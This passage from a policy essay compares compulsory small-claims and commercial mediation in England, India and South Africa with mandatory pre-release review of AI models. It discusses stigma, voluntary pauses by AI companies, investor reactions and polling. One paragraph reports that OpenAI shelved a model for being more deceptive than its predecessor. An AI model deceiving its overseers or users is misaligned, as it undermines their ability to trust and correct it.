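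The English duty to mediate small claims is light. When the government announced it, Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan* reported that attendance alone would satisfy it and that mediators would not have to say whether the parties had made an effort. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Small Claims* (2026) that judges can penalise a party that fails to engage appropriately. But a judge who hears nothing from the mediator will find it much easier to establish that a party missed the appointment than that it attended and made little effort.

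#### India and South Africa

Compulsory mediation has settled few commercial disputes in India. Since 2018, businesses with commercial disputes above 300,000 rupees have had to apply for mediation before suing, unless they need urgent relief. Mint's *Lakhs of commercial cases enter mandatory mediation, barely 2% settle* reports that about 1.75 per cent of more than 270,000 applications ended in settlement. Lawyers told the newspaper that the other side often fails to appear, or sends someone without the authority to settle. Companies also worry that mediating early could weaken their negotiating position.

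So in India, a universal duty did not remove the fear of looking weak. One explanation is that applying reveals little about a claimant, since the law requires it of all of them, but real negotiation is still a choice, and the other side can treat any later concession as weakness.

Attendance at mediation can become routine without the exchange improving. In the South African province of Gauteng, compulsory mediation has shortened the wait for a trial to around six months. But Mondaq's *Civil Law Update Seminar 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers there worry about parties who attend only to meet the requirement, and that one court is dealing with hundreds of applications a week to force others to comply.

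| Scheme | How parties entered | Take-up | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, first 23 months | Compulsory | More than 3,000 mediations | About 40% of mediations |
| Central London pilot | Automatic, with a right to object | Objections in about 80% of cases | Not comparable |
| England, 2021 | Opt-in, with opt-out for some from May | 20,831 mediations | 55% of mediations |
| England, August 2024 to August 2025 | Compulsory | 56,268 of 81,206 referred cases | 35% of mediations |
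| India since 2018 | Compulsory application | More than 270,000 applications | About 1.75% of applications |

None of these figures measures stigma directly. Together they suggest that compulsion can bring in many people who would not have volunteered, and that a fair number of them then find the process useful. They provide little evidence that people had stayed away mainly because they feared looking weak.

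#### Where the comparison breaks down

In a lawsuit, the opposing party might exploit weakness. If a defendant seems keen to settle, the claimant can ask for more money. An AI developer under review faces an official who gains nothing by driving a hard bargain, and the people it worries about, such as customers and rivals, do not take part in the review.

Mediation also leaves both sides free to walk away, whereas a developer must stop at a hold point, and what it tells a reviewer may become a reason to stop its model. Even if universal coverage made the developer comfortable with being seen under review, it could still have good reason to say as little as possible.

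Reviews also look more routine when there are many of them. English mediators handle more than 50,000 small claims a year, and newspapers don't report on a typical one. The leading AI developers might go through about 37 reviews a year between them, few enough for journalists to follow every one. AI reviews may take several years to seem routine, and one spectacular failure could make them newsworthy again.

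In one respect, it should be easier for review to look routine in AI than in court. Most litigants appear in court once or twice, while the large AI developers would go through review many times. Their customers could compare each review with the last and learn what a normal one looks like, if regulators published basic figures such as the typical length.

### How pauses by AI companies were received

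A few companies have chosen to slow down or hold back models without compulsory reviews. Their record suggests that developers fear losing ground to rivals at least as much as looking unsafe.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. At the time, Semafor presented the change as a way to avoid slowing down, and Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so the headline was too strong. But the company now treats such a pause as a choice rather than an obligation that holds whatever its rivals do.

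A company that pauses alone loses time and may lose customers, even if everyone admires its caution. A universal duty addresses this problem more reliably than it addresses stigma, because it makes rivals wait too. That would also explain why companies that dislike delay have asked for rules. Wiblin, who favours slowing development, writes that the companies are "begging" for more time. This overstates their agreement, but several leaders have said similar things in public. When Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay, Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Agreeing was easy, though, and none of them promised to stop if the others did not.

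Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different view a few days later. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He offered the delay as proof that a company could be trusted to decide for itself, and evidently did not think that admitting it would make Meta look weak. This fits Spence's account to some extent, because delay is expensive. But a company can describe an ordinary postponement as a safety measure, and without an outside reviewer nobody can easily tell the difference.

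OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for being more deceptive than its predecessor gave customers more information, because it was clearly not a routine delay. They had good reason to conclude that OpenAI had found a serious problem. They could also conclude that its tests worked and that it would cancel a launch because of the results.

Investors do not seem to have been deterred. The day after the news broke, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may not agree to that valuation, and such talks usually begin well before the press reports them. OpenAI's revenue had also grown quickly. The report is therefore only weak evidence that the cancellation did no harm, and it provides no evidence that the cancellation helped.

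Officials reacted differently to the autumn's pauses and warnings. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House accord but also vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press describes him as encouraging "self-policing". Senator Elizabeth Warren, by contrast, took the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive as an example of why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. To a legislator who shares her view, a company that avoids outside review may look worse than one that undergoes it.

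Wiblin thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, moved opinion in Congress more than any other events. If he is right, a developer has more to fear from an incident that a review might have prevented than from the review itself. Companies may still see it differently, because the burden of a review is certain while an incident may never happen.

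The companies made all of these decisions themselves, so they are an imperfect guide to how people would react to a legally required review. A company that chooses to pause controls the announcement and can present itself as responsible. It has less control over how the pause is seen when an official orders it to wait, unless every competitor is waiting under the same rule.

### What the public has been asked

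Most Americans favour more caution about AI. In a September AP-NORC poll reported by the Associated Press, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites polls, which he does not name, in which 67 per cent said AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

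These answers concern the pace of AI and the rules for it, not what people would think of a particular model that had to undergo review. Someone can support food inspections and still avoid a restaurant after seeing an inspector go in. No published survey or market study appears to measure how customers, investors or the public perceive a model under mandated review, so claims that review would frighten or reassure buyers are guesses.

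A survey experiment could help show, at modest cost, whether people see review as a sign of weakness or as routine. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups and describe the same model to each. One group would read that the law requires review of every such model, another that the developer had asked for the review, and a third that officials had extended it. The fourth would read nothing about review. Each person would then estimate the chance of a serious problem and say whether they would use the model. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups in which 40 and 50 per cent would use the model, researchers would need about 385 people per group, or roughly 1,540 in all. Business buyers would be more informative than the general public but harder to recruit.

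Real purchases would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. If a federal law subjected every leading model to review on the same day, researchers would have no unreviewed models for comparison. State laws don't help much, because companies usually release a model across the whole country. The formal proceedings that the European Commission reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic might let researchers compare purchases in Europe with purchases elsewhere. But that comparison would show how customers respond when a regulator singles out two companies, which a universal duty is meant to avoid.
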